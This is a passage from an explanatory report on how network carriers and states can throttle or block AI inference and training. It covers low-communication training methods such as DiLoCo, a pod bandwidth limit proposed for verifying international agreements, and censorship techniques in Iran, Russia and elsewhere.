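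Bandwidth needs add up over long agent sessions. In Prasanna's model, a 20-step session in which 30% of the steps change site moves about 25 gigabytes between sites, even with the smaller cache. Ten new sessions per second would need about 2 Tb/s. Lost packets reduce the usable bandwidth, because a common protocol for moving data between AI chips resends everything in transit after a single loss. Prasanna estimates that on a 400 Gb/s link with a 56-millisecond round trip, losing one packet in 100,000 leaves only 24% of the bandwidth for useful data.

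Prasanna concludes that if the first token has to appear within 40 milliseconds, the two sites must lie within about one metropolitan area, however much bandwidth connects them. Propagation alone doesn't explain so short a radius, since light covers 1,000 km of fiber in 5 milliseconds. Prefill in the 70-billion-parameter example already takes 29 times the target. Few current services aim for 40 milliseconds; the voice apps, for example, have delays of a second or more. For a looser target, propagation makes up less than 2% of the wait even at 4,000 km.

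*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a system from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University that splits inference between data centers. With 512 chips doing prefill on 32,000-token prompts, two models of conventional design would need 2.1 and 3.8 Tb/s between sites, while a newer model with a much smaller cache would need about 170 Gb/s. The system sends only long prompts to the remote site, and the local site can still handle any request from start to finish, so cutting the connection would remove the remote site's capacity without ending the service. In a case study, the remote site raised the number of requests served by 54%, but the gain over a conventional system of equal cost was only about 15%.

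Another kind of split has no such fallback. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), a local machine runs some of the model's layers and a remote one runs the rest, so intermediate results must cross the network throughout the reply. The system generated roughly 8 to 17 tokens per second. Because neither machine holds the whole model, cutting the connection stops the reply partway through.

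### Other ways to reach a model

An AI company can keep copies of its model in several regions and direct each request to one that works. Arelion expects models to spread to regional data centers much as web content spread through CDNs. Distributing the copies requires little network capacity. A trillion-parameter model of 2 terabytes would take about 27 minutes to send over a 10 Gb/s link. Afterward, the copy can answer requests without that link, unless the service depends on a central site for functions such as logins.

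Companies have reasons to do this even if no carrier threatens them. Demand peaks at different hours in different regions, and *SkyWalker* (2025), a system that shares requests among regional copies, cut costs by 25% compared with other systems. But a second region can take over only as many requests as its spare chips can handle. Regional copies also can't help users if their own access provider blocks the service, or if a national gateway between them and every copy does.

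A customer can prepare for failures by using several AI providers. Li and Du (2026), in *HACO*, propose sending the same request to more than one model, provider or region, and cite damage to cables in the Red Sea as one reason. Their software adds candidates until the estimated chance that at least one succeeds is high enough. Two candidates that each work 90% of the time give

1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 99%.

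The calculation assumes that the candidates fail independently, which isn't true if they share a carrier. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. A different provider's model will also give different answers, which matters to a business that has tested its product with only one model. The arrangement protects the customer but not the provider. If a carrier interferes with one provider's traffic, customers who can switch to a rival within seconds will do so, which gives the carrier more leverage over that provider.

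The remaining option is to run a model locally. Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, and anyone with a suitable computer can run these open-weight models. Nguyen and colleagues ran a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 122 billion parameters on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. At four bits per parameter, the weights come to about 61 gigabytes, which would take around 80 minutes to download at 100 Mb/s and would fit on a portable drive. After that, no carrier can interrupt the model's written answers. The user still needs a connection for web search and other online tools, and cannot run a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

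## Can training be made to need so little bandwidth that throttling fails?

Throttling works against ordinary multi-site training because a full set of gradients has to cross the links at every step. In low-communication training, each site trains alone for many steps between synchronizations. In Google's tests, this approach needed less than a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, so only the most severe throttling would be effective against it. A lasting cut would still harm training, and the tests used models thousands of times smaller than the one in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example.

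### Training alone and sharing the difference

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023. Every site starts from the same parameters, θ. Each one then trains its own copy on its own share of the text for H steps, without contacting the others. Site m ends up with slightly different parameters, θₘ, and subtracts them from the starting point. The M sites then exchange these differences and average them:

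Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

The result, Δ, is the outer gradient. It is used like an ordinary gradient but condenses H steps of work at every site. Subtracting Δ from θ would give the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo instead feeds Δ to a second optimizer with momentum, which carries part of each earlier update into the next. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports that this improves the model greatly compared with plain averaging. All sites then begin the next H steps from the same new parameters.

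An outer gradient is as large as an ordinary one (16 terabits for a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per value), but the sites send it only once every H steps. With H = 500 and five seconds per step, the sites would exchange that much every 42 minutes, an average of 6.4 Gb/s. But they stop training during the exchange, so a 6.4 Gb/s link would add another 42 minutes each time and double the total training time. One 800 Gb/s wavelength would add 20 seconds.

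It is less certain how large H can be without harming the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews early tests by several groups. A model with 150 million parameters did about as well with an H of 500 as with ordinary training. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than with ordinary training when H was 125, and worse still when it was 500.

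Adding sites can also reduce quality. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites measurements in which a run spread over eight sites needed 1.5 times as much computing as a run at one site to reach the same result. If the penalty keeps growing at that rate, the 23 sites of the 10-gigawatt example would need about 1.8 times as much, and a 100-day run would take about 180 days. Throttling the ordinary version of that run to 10% of its bandwidth would stretch it to 140 days at most. On those figures, switching to DiLoCo would make sense only if the throttling were more severe than that. Google's newer results, described below, suggest a much smaller penalty.

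### Lower peaks, and no waiting for the slowest site

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, removes most of the waiting. It divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes them in turn, so the traffic becomes a steady stream instead of a burst every H steps. While a fragment is in transit, the sites continue training for a few steps and merge the result when it arrives. The average bandwidth is roughly

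size of a full set of gradients / (H × time per step).

Streaming DiLoCo also found that 4 bits per value were enough for the exchange. Epoch AI estimates that all three changes together reduce the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100 compared with ordinary data parallelism.

The merged fragment is slightly out of date when it arrives, and one that is too old makes the model worse. According to *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), the Streaming DiLoCo paper reported negligible harm from delays of up to five steps. *LACCO* allows a delay of H steps. Each site keeps two versions of the parameters and trains one while the outer gradient of the other crosses the network, then swaps them. This would suit a slow link, but Kopyshevskiy and colleagues have tried it only on models of up to half a billion parameters with 16 copies, and they leave slow or failed sites to future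 work.

Slow sites are a problem for Streaming DiLoCo too, because all sites still have to train in step. Google published a solution, Decoupled DiLoCo, in April 2026. Each site trains at its own pace and reports its progress to a central synchronizer, a program that runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared version of the model. When a fragment's turn comes, the synchronizer waits until at least K sites have reported. It collects the fragment from those sites, merges their changes, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends the new fragment to every site it can reach. Sites that didn't report don't affect that round's merge and receive the missed updates later.

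In most of its experiments, Google used 24 fragments, synchronized each one every 24 steps and set K to 1, so a single site was enough to proceed. The synchronizer doesn't usually proceed with one, however. If it has time to spare, it waits a little longer for others. The spare time is

spare time = 2 × time per step − (time to reach K sites + time to synchronize the fragment),

because Google allows two steps for each exchange. This short wait turned out to be important. In a test with chips of different speeds, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the synchronizer went ahead with whichever site reported first. With the extra wait it recovered to 37.0, and no chips sat idle.

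### What Google measured

The table shows the bandwidth needed to train a model with 5 billion parameters across eight data centers while keeping the chips computing 95% of the time. The figures come from a simulation in the Decoupled DiLoCo paper.

| Method | One-second steps | Five-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 198 Gb/s | 40 Gb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits per value | 3.3 Gb/s | 0.68 Gb/s |
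| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits per value | 0.84 Gb/s | 0.17 Gb/s |

The method accounts for about a factor of 60, and sending fewer bits accounts for a factor of 4. Cutting the bits further by simple rounding would gain little, because the model's error on fresh text rose by 0.09% at 4 bits but by 32% at 2 bits.

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the bandwidth between regions was 2 to 5 Gb/s, which data centers can often get from their existing internet connections. The run went about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same data center, and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary synchronization over the same links. The paper calls the comparison with ordinary synchronization "somewhat contrived", since a company planning an ordinary run would reserve more bandwidth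 in advance. But a company that lost most of its reserved bandwidth to throttling would be in this position, so the comparison is fair for judging a carrier's power.

Decoupled DiLoCo produced models about as good as those trained with ordinary data parallelism. At 9 billion parameters, the largest size at which Google compared quality, it averaged 68.0 on text tasks and 55.3 on image tasks, against 67.8 and 56.2 for data parallelism. These runs used eight groups of chips. With 16 groups, a 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse, which fits Epoch AI's concern about adding sites, though the team expects larger models and more training text to reduce the gap.

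Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so that one fails about every 26 seconds. With the chips divided into eight independent groups, 88% of the computing time went into useful training. With data parallelism, the figure was 58% if the system could drop failed chips and continue with the rest, and 27% if it couldn't. Douillard's summary gives the 27% figure. Google's real experiments reproduced the simulated failures on only around a thousand chips.

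### What a carrier could still do

The formula for average bandwidth gives a rough estimate of these savings in the 10-gigawatt example. A full set of gradients there is 1.15 petabits, and a step takes 4.8 seconds. Synchronizing each fragment every 24 steps would take about 10 Tb/s at 16 bits per value, or 2.5 Tb/s at 4 bits. The links carry 6 Pb/s, so a carrier could remove 99.8% of the bandwidth without slowing the run. With ordinary synchronization, cutting the links to 1% of their bandwidth would make the run four to five times longer. The estimate assumes that the method works for a model 8,000 times larger than the largest one in Google's quality tests.

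A company that needs so little bandwidth can also look for a replacement link. At 4 bits per value, a trillion-parameter model's outer gradient would take about 400 seconds to cross a 10 Gb/s business connection. If each training step takes five seconds, that allows one exchange every 80 steps, which is within the range researchers have tried on small models. The 72-trillion-parameter model in the 10-gigawatt example would need eight hours per exchange, or about 6,000 steps, which is far outside that range. The biggest runs would therefore still depend on the owners of large fiber routes between the sites.

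If a carrier throttled the links even further, training would continue, but the model would probably get worse. Slower exchanges would use up the spare time in which the synchronizer waits for more sites, so it would merge fewer sites at once. In the test where it merged fewer sites, image scores fell by almost a third. The operator could recover that time by synchronizing less often, but this would also lower the model's quality somewhat. Google didn't test either case with a deliberately throttled link.

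A site that a carrier cuts off can keep training on its own copy of the model. After a short interruption, it picks up the fragments it missed. After a long one, it has to copy the current parameters and the optimizer's records from another site, which together are about three times the size of the model. Google allows 24 steps for this. With a trillion parameters, 16 bits per value and five-second steps, the site has to receive 48 terabits in two minutes, which requires 400 Gb/s. Staying in the run at 4 bits per value requires only about 33 Gb/s. If a carrier throttled every link to 100 Gb/s, the sites in the run would be unaffected, but a site that dropped out could not return within Google's limit. The operator could raise the limit or send the copy over another link, and the other sites could keep training without the missing site.

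The synchronizer is a more attractive target. If no site can reach it, all of them can keep training, but their copies of the model diverge until the connection returns. Google ran it on stable machines and divided it into one part per site, and the failures in the experiments were chip failures. Because the synchronizer needs no AI chips, an operator could cheaply keep a spare in another city with a different carrier. But its parts have to communicate with each other, so a network cut that separates them can stop the merging even if every machine is working.

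*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) tries to make synchronization less fragile, because one failed link can make ordinary DiLoCo lose a whole exchange. In one version, workers form random pairs and each pair averages its parameters. One round roughly halves the squared distance between the model copies and their common average, and a missed exchange only leaves the copies a little further apart. The tests covered models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Pairing does not help when two groups of sites have no connection between them.

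The simulated chip failures are also a poor stand-in for a carrier's actions because they happened at random and left most of the eight groups working at any moment. Douillard reports that training also survived the loss of whole groups, which is closer to a severed link. But a carrier that serves several sites can disconnect them together and time the cuts to do the most damage. In the worst case, every site is cut off from the others, and the company is left with several separate runs, each with a fraction of its total computing power.

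### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which is already easier to divide between sites, can also run over slower links. Epoch AI explains that generating attempts usually takes more chip time than computing the corrections. The sites that generate attempts can also use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they can keep working while new parameters arrive. Prime Intellect, a company that organizes training over the internet, trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, this way in 2025. The chips that generated attempts supplied four times as much computing power as the chips that computed the corrections.

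*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) distinguishes the new parameters sent to the generating sites from the gradients that several training sites would exchange. The parameters are easier to compress because many updates are too small to change a value stored at low precision. Most of the model therefore stays exactly the same from one version to the next, and the training site only has to send the values that changed.

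In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate that if 99% of the values stay the same, the update is about 100 times smaller, with no loss of accuracy. This is a simplified estimate, and the real saving depends on how compactly the software can list the positions of the changed values. A full 16-bit copy of a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes and takes about eight and a half minutes to send at 1 Gb/s, while one percent of it takes about five seconds. The updates also don't need a special network, because *AReaL-DTE* (2026) can pass them between clusters through shared storage.

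Some runs send even less because they leave the original model unchanged and train only a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a system in which the smallest kind of adapter is only a few megabytes. Each megabyte takes eight seconds to send at 1 Mb/s, so a carrier would have to throttle the link to almost nothing to delay the run. An adapter can't change a model as much as full training can, so it can't replace full training in every run.

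Cutting the connection would still disrupt training. The generating sites can continue with their last version of the model, but after a few more updates their attempts would be too old to use, and the training site would have to generate its own. Sending less parameter data also doesn't reduce the gradient data that multiple training sites exchange, which comes to 128 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model at 32 bits per value.

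How well this works for the best models is unclear. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse in later tests than the model it started from, but adds that the cause may have nothing to do with the network. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, said that researchers understood reinforcement learning less well than earlier methods. The article also argues that companies' continued push for giant data centers suggests that training at separate sites is much less efficient. However, it predates Decoupled DiLoCo, and efficiency isn't the only reason to prefer a large campus.

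### Training over the public internet

Training over home and office connections is a harder test of these methods. Kryś and colleagues call training "decentralised" when many independent contributors provide the computers, and "distributed" when one organization coordinates several sites. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 Mb/s. Epoch AI calculates that ordinary data parallelism at that speed would take 5,000 years to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters.

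Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters, using DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges. The computers worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes synchronizing, or about a sixth of the total time. Epoch AI thinks that better compression and continuous exchange could make much larger models possible.

Two projects have since supported this view. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they liked. Their machines exchanged data infrequently and compressed it heavily. The model is broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in single data centers.

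The other project used pipeline parallelism, which normally sends far too much data for a home connection. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) compressed the intermediate results between layers about 100 times, so that links of a few hundred megabits per second were enough. Over 40 days, 330 contributing computers trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the run continued because several computers held each part of the model and the software rerouted work around any that had left.

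Such a run would be hard for a carrier to throttle because the contributors use many access providers in many places. A carrier that served enough of the contributors could still disrupt it. In tests on a smaller model, Avraham and colleagues found that training got worse when fewer than about 85% of the computers took part in an exchange, though it recovered once the software removed the missing ones. The project also relied on a single service to admit newcomers, so blocking that service would have stopped the run from replacing the computers it lost.

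Training runs over the public internet remain small. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest AI models. The computing used in such runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading companies. After comparing the networks with earlier volunteer projects and Bitcoin, Epoch AI concluded that they might grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but probably wouldn't catch up this decade. It expects the number of chips, rather than bandwidth, to limit them. Kryś and colleagues also expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead, since they can adopt the same methods. Public-internet training is therefore good evidence that slow links can support training, but it doesn't give the largest developers a replacement for their own data centers.

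### A limit that stops training but allows text inference

Because low-communication training may need so little bandwidth, it is unclear whether any limit could stop it while still letting a model answer written requests. Scher and Thiergart propose a limit that governments could use to verify an international agreement against large training runs. Inspectors would divide a data center's chips into groups called pods. Chips in the same pod could exchange data at full speed, but special equipment would let very little data pass between a pod and anything outside it. Inspectors could check this with visits and cameras, without seeing the code, the model or the data.

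Their worked example uses pods of 128 H100s, an NVIDIA chip, and the Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. With ordinary data parallelism, the gradients come to about 812 gigabytes at two bytes per value, and a step takes 6.2 seconds:

812 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction.

Scher and Thiergart then assume better methods, with pods that synchronize 100 times less often and send 100 times less data each time. This 10,000-fold saving reduces the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. The assumption is generous, since Google's runs with 24 steps between exchanges and 4 bits per value save about 100-fold by the same calculation. The hundredfold compression comes from a test that only adjusted existing models, and the two savings might not combine fully.

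For inference, they start from Meta's report that 16 chips can read about 5,000 tokens of prompts per second. A pod of 128 chips could read 40,000. At 17 bits per token, that is

40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits = 680,000 b/s = 85 KB/s.

Writing replies is slower and needs only about 17 KB/s. The proposed limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) is just above what inference needs and far below what training needs.

| Traffic in or out of one pod | Bandwidth |
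|---|---|
| Gradients, ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Gradients, after a 10,000-fold saving | 13.1 MB/s |
| **Proposed limit** | **125 KB/s** |
| Tokens, reading prompts | 85 KB/s |
| Tokens, writing replies | 17 KB/s |

In ordinary training, sending gradients takes about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as sending tokens. It still takes about 150 times as much after the assumed saving of roughly 10,000-fold. Training under the bandwidth limit would be possible but hardly worthwhile, because even the most bandwidth-efficient training would take roughly 100 times as long as it would with enough bandwidth.

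Scher and Thiergart call these numbers illustrative. The gap is narrower for pipeline parallelism. In their example, 128 pods that each hold part of a very deep model could pass on only 12.5 tokens per second. With 100-fold compression, about what *Agora* later achieved on a much smaller model, they could pass on 1,250. Llama's actual training processed 2.6 million tokens per second, about 2,000 times that rate. Models with narrower connections between their layers could reduce the gap further.

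The limit also has practical problems. Loading Llama's parameters into a pod at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that allows full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Images and video might not fit under the limit. A government could easily reverse the arrangement by changing the network equipment, which would help if the countries later agreed to allow large runs but would also make the agreement easy to abandon. The limit also does little against training that consists mostly of generating text or attempts for a model to learn from, because generation is inference. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless rate the idea as highly feasible within two years if inspectors have access to the building.

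A carrier cannot impose this limit, which works between pods, because its equipment begins where the cables leave the site. On those cables, token traffic grows with the number of pods but gradient traffic does not, because the pods can combine their gradients before sending them to the other sites, as in NVIDIA's test. With the 10,000-fold saving, a site training the 405-billion-parameter model would need 13.1 MB/s however many pods it had. Inference would need the same bandwidth at 154 pods, each reading prompts at 85 KB/s. A site with more than about 20,000 chips could therefore need more bandwidth for text inference than for its share of a training run, and no limit on its outside connection would stop the training without also disrupting the inference.

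With the 100-fold saving that Google has demonstrated, training and text would need equal bandwidth only at about 2 million chips, so a carrier could still throttle training at a smaller site and leave most text alone. But real services send around 200 times more data per token than the 17 bits assumed here, and a larger site would probably train a larger model, so the true number of chips could be much higher or lower. A carrier that applied the same 1 Mb/s limit at the edge of the site would throttle text instead of training, because the connection would carry only about six streamed replies at a time, while all the pods inside could keep training together at full speed.

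## How do carriers and states block or slow traffic to an AI service?

A text conversation with an AI model uses so little bandwidth that a carrier usually has to block it completely to stop it. The carrier can block it at several points along a request's path. States seldom need their own equipment at every point, because they can order carriers to act or own the carrier that runs the national gateway.

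Blunt methods are hard to evade, but they also cut off banks, hospitals and the state's own offices. Selective methods spare other traffic, but the carrier's equipment first has to identify the AI service's traffic. A virtual private network (VPN) makes that harder by sending a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere, often abroad, so the carrier sees only a connection to that server.

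| Method | Where it happens | How fast it works | What else stops | Does a VPN help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a line | Operators' ports and cables | At once | Everything on the line | No |
| Withdrawing routes | Border routers | Minutes | Everything at those addresses | No |
| False or missing DNS answers | Resolvers, or equipment on the path | As saved answers expire | Little | Usually |
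| Blocking addresses | Routers | Almost at once | Every service at the same address | Until the carrier blocks the VPN too |
| Filtering by site name | Inspection equipment at access providers or gateways | At the next connection | Little | Until the carrier blocks the VPN too |
| Allowing only an approved list | Usually the national gateway | At once, if the equipment is in place | Everything not on the list | Rarely |

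### Disconnecting lines and withdrawing routes

Two days before Uganda's presidential election of January 2026, the country's telecoms regulator told mobile operators to suspend public internet access at 18:00. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) reports that traffic at the national exchange point fell from about 72 Gb/s to 1 Gb/s. Access partly returned four days later, after the incumbent had won, and fully on 26 January. The regulator needed no equipment because the operators could switch off their own service, but it depended on them to comply.

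A government can also reverse a shutdown quickly and repeat it. In April 2026, Sudan had ten outages in eleven days, all tied to national exams and following a fixed daily pattern, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Ohlsen notes in *Natural disasters and government interference* that such shutdowns were the most common kind of disruption that quarter.

A state can instead have its carriers withdraw their routes but leave the lines connected. Egypt's large access providers did this on the night of 27 January 2011, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Most of the country's routes disappeared within about an hour and returned on 2 February. Anyone who collects BGP announcements can see such a withdrawal, and researchers later used records of these announcements to study the Egyptian shutdown.

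Iran partly used the same method during the fuel-price protests of November 2019. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the share of the country's address blocks with a public route fell from 85% to 55%. In its later shutdowns, Iran left most routes in place but discarded the traffic.

### How Iran discards traffic at its gateway

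The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) carries most of Iran's international traffic. During a shutdown, its routers keep announcing the country's addresses but silently drop traffic sent to those addresses. The country therefore still appears online to anyone who watches only the route announcements.

*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reconstructs how Iran's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) cut off internet traffic on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests. At 11:42 UTC, TIC began withdrawing routes for IPv6, the newer address system, which normally carried less than 1% of the traffic coming into Iran. Traffic on the older system, IPv4, began to fall at 16:30 and had almost stopped by 18:45. At 19:00, TIC also disconnected from several foreign transit providers and from every network with which it exchanged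 traffic for free. Yet about 98% of the IPv4 addresses that normally had a route still had one.

The pattern of the collapse suggests that one organization enforced it. Between 7 and 16 January, the number of machines visible from abroad fell by 99% at the state telecom company, 96% at commercial access providers and 94% on mobile networks. Some networks that seemed to survive, including the Iranian CDN ArvanCloud, used foreign carriers, so their traffic never crossed TIC's gateway and the state could not use the gateway to block it.

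Iran also has a domestic network, the National Information Network, which can work without international connections. The authorities cut it too in the first days of the January shutdown, but in a longer shutdown it lets banks and government services continue. An AI service with its own chips in Iran could keep answering users over this network, while one hosted abroad could not.

A second shutdown began as the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Cloudflare recorded a fall in traffic on 28 February to well under 1% of the previous level. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 days from 1 March to 26 May, while IT Brief New Zealand gives 88. The counts differ mostly because of the starting date, as the scans behind the 86-day figure already showed signs of partial blocking on 28 February. On 18 March, the worst day, about 4,000 Iranian machines answered these scans, compared with roughly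 800,000 before the January shutdown.

Iranian traffic returned to 40% of the year's maximum on 26 May, according to Cloudflare (2026). It later reached 90% of the level before the shutdown, then settled at about 59%, roughly where it had been in February. Scans suggested a much stronger recovery, counting 3.6 times as many machines in Iran as before January, but most of the extra machines didn't exist. Equipment at the gateway was forging replies, even from addresses that no machine can use.

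### False DNS answers and blocked addresses

A customer whose access provider withholds or falsifies DNS answers can switch to another resolver. Iran's system is harder to avoid because its filtering equipment intercepts DNS queries on their way to any resolver. If the queried name is banned, the equipment returns an internal address that leads to a block notice.

Users can encrypt DNS queries so that equipment on the path can't read them, but a state can block the well-known resolvers that accept encrypted queries. Devices also save DNS answers for a while, so a new block reaches some users later than others. DNS blocking does little damage to unrelated services, but an AI service uses many domain names, and parts of it keep working if the censor misses some of them.

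Blocking by IP address takes effect as soon as routers receive the rule, and encryption doesn't prevent it because every packet must carry a readable destination address. Its main drawback is that services share addresses. A carrier that blocked the address of the Cloudflare machine in front of ChatGPT could also cut off the websites of unrelated shops, newspapers and public offices.

Parts of an AI service that have their own addresses lack this protection. For example, if no other service shares the address of one of OpenAI's voice relays, a carrier can block that address and stop voice conversations with little disruption to other services.

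A VPN gets around both methods as long as its server is reachable. The carrier sees the VPN server's address instead of the AI service's, and the DNS query travels inside the tunnel. The carrier can block that address too, so the VPN company has to keep finding new ones.

### Reading the site name in an encrypted connection

A carrier can pick out one service at a shared address because most encrypted connections begin with a readable label. Web connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), and in the opening exchange, or handshake, the phone usually sends the name of the site it is connecting to. The CDN needs this field, called the Server Name Indication (SNI), to identify which customer's site the visitor wants.

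Iran's filtering equipment looks for banned names in the first data packet of each connection. When it finds one, it sends a forged message that resets the connection, and the browser shows a network error. Russia uses SNI in a similar way, according to the hosting company RUVDS. Russia's filtering devices, known as TSPU, sit inside the access providers' networks, so the state can filter centrally without a single gateway like TIC's.

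If the equipment checks only the start of each connection, a new blocking rule may not cut off connections that are already open. A ChatGPT user in the middle of a conversation might therefore notice nothing until the browser has to reconnect.

A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), hides the site name as well. Cloudflare introduced it on its servers in October 2024. A state can still refuse every connection that uses ECH and force browsers to fall back on a readable name, so RUVDS goes too far when it writes that ECH rules out selective blocking altogether. Refusing those connections would also block every site that can't be reached without ECH, so the state would lose some of the precision that makes SNI filtering attractive.

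The same inspection equipment can slow a connection instead of ending it. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (Aryapour, 2025) describes how Iran combined throttling with DNS interference and protocol filtering during the war of June 2025. The country's networks stayed visible in global routing, but its international traffic fell by about 90%.

Milder throttling can be hard to see in national figures. In the days before the January 2026 shutdown, Iranians reported severe slowdowns in particular districts, sometimes on mobile networks and sometimes on fixed lines. Aceto and colleagues found that by 4 January, traffic from Iran that Cloudflare classed as human had dropped to about 35% of its maximum, while the share from automated programs had risen. A holiday on 2 January may explain part of the drop, but they suggest that people give up on an unreliable connection while programs keep trying.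 If they are right, such throttling would drive people away from a chatbot sooner than it would stop an AI agent that retries automatically.

### Allowing only an approved list

The methods so far let traffic pass unless a rule forbids it, whereas an allowlist blocks everything except approved traffic. It is the most effective method against VPNs because the state doesn't have to recognize a VPN to block it, but it also blocks every harmless service that isn't on the list.

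Aryapour reports that in 2025 Iran's network filtered by protocol, forwarding DNS and ordinary web traffic and dropping everything else, including any VPN that didn't look like web traffic. After the January 2026 shutdown, the authorities approved particular services. Aceto and colleagues cite a list from FilterWatch, a digital rights project with contacts inside Iran, that includes Google's search engine, Gmail, GitHub, the two main app stores and ChatGPT. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X still required circumvention tools. International traffic was a quarter of what it had been before the shutdown.

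The authorities also approved access for particular people. Cloudflare mentions reports of "white SIM cards" that gave selected users wider access. At the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants for a connection had to prove their identity in person, register fixed addresses and sign a promise not to misuse it. Unlike an ordinary block, these arrangements tie each connection to a known person.

ChatGPT was on Iran's list even though OpenAI doesn't offer it there. Gooya News' *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026), which draws on the Iranian news agency Fars, explains that the communications ministry had been getting around OpenAI's restriction within the country's network infrastructure, so users could open the app without doing anything themselves. In June 2026, Azerbaijan rose to third place in a ranking of ChatGPT use because Iranian traffic was passing through it, according to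 Digiato's *آذربایجان با انتقال ترافیک اینترنت ایران در رده‌بندی جهانی مصرف ChatGPT سوم* (2026). This routing would have made those users appear to OpenAI to be in Azerbaijan.

In October 2026 the workaround stopped working, and Iranians who opened ChatGPT saw a message that their country was not supported. Fars attributes this to American sanctions and gives no indication that Iran itself had blocked the service. Iranians therefore lost access to ChatGPT at one point in 2026 because their own state discarded the traffic, and at another because the American provider refused it.

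Most circumvention tools failed during the January shutdown, though users reported that more were working by 27 January. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports users' complaints that the restored internet was slower and that Instagram and TikTok were extremely hard to reach even with a VPN. Widespread VPN use also worries the government. Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said that filtering had weakened the state's control over online security and that Iran had felt the consequences in its recent wars, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*.

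### Did Russia block ChatGPT in September 2026?

On 6 September 2026, Russians began to complain that ChatGPT would not open. The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026) reports complaints from 27 regions on Detector404, a website that collects outage reports. Such complaints show that a problem is widespread but not what caused it. ChatGPT had never been officially available in Russia, so OpenAI itself could have caused the failure.

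Testing each step of a connection separately can tell these causes apart. OONI, a nonprofit project that measures censorship with volunteers in about 170 countries, looks up the site's address, connects to it, performs the TLS handshake and then requests the page. A failure at the first step points to DNS. If the page request reaches the server and the server returns a refusal, the service rather than the network is blocking the user.

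Before 6 September, requests from Russian users of ChatGPT reached OpenAI, which recognized the Russian address and returned an error, according to AndroidInsider.ru's *Что стало с приложением ChatGPT на Android после блокировки в России* (2026). Afterward, the connection broke during the TLS handshake. Comss, a Russian technology site, tested it from five places in Russia. Each time, connections to chatgpt.com failed, but connections to other names on the same server succeeded.

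These tests make a broken line, a missing route or a blocked address unlikely, because any of those would have affected the other names too. The results fit SNI filtering well. OpenAI's public record showed no global outage on 6 or 7 September that could explain the problem.

The evidence has gaps, however. Antipov wrote on 7 September that nobody had published a reliable technical report with reproducible measurements (*В России появились новые проблемы с доступом к ChatGPT*, 2026). AndroidInsider.ru and The Moscow Times both rely on Comss's five tests, so their agreement adds little evidence. Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator, had not announced a block. Access returned after several hours, according to BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026).

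Something between Russian users and OpenAI probably identified connections to chatgpt.com by the domain name and cut them for a few hours. It could have been a test of a planned block, a decision that officials reversed or a mistake in a filter's settings. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which, so it would be premature to call this a confirmed state block of ChatGPT.

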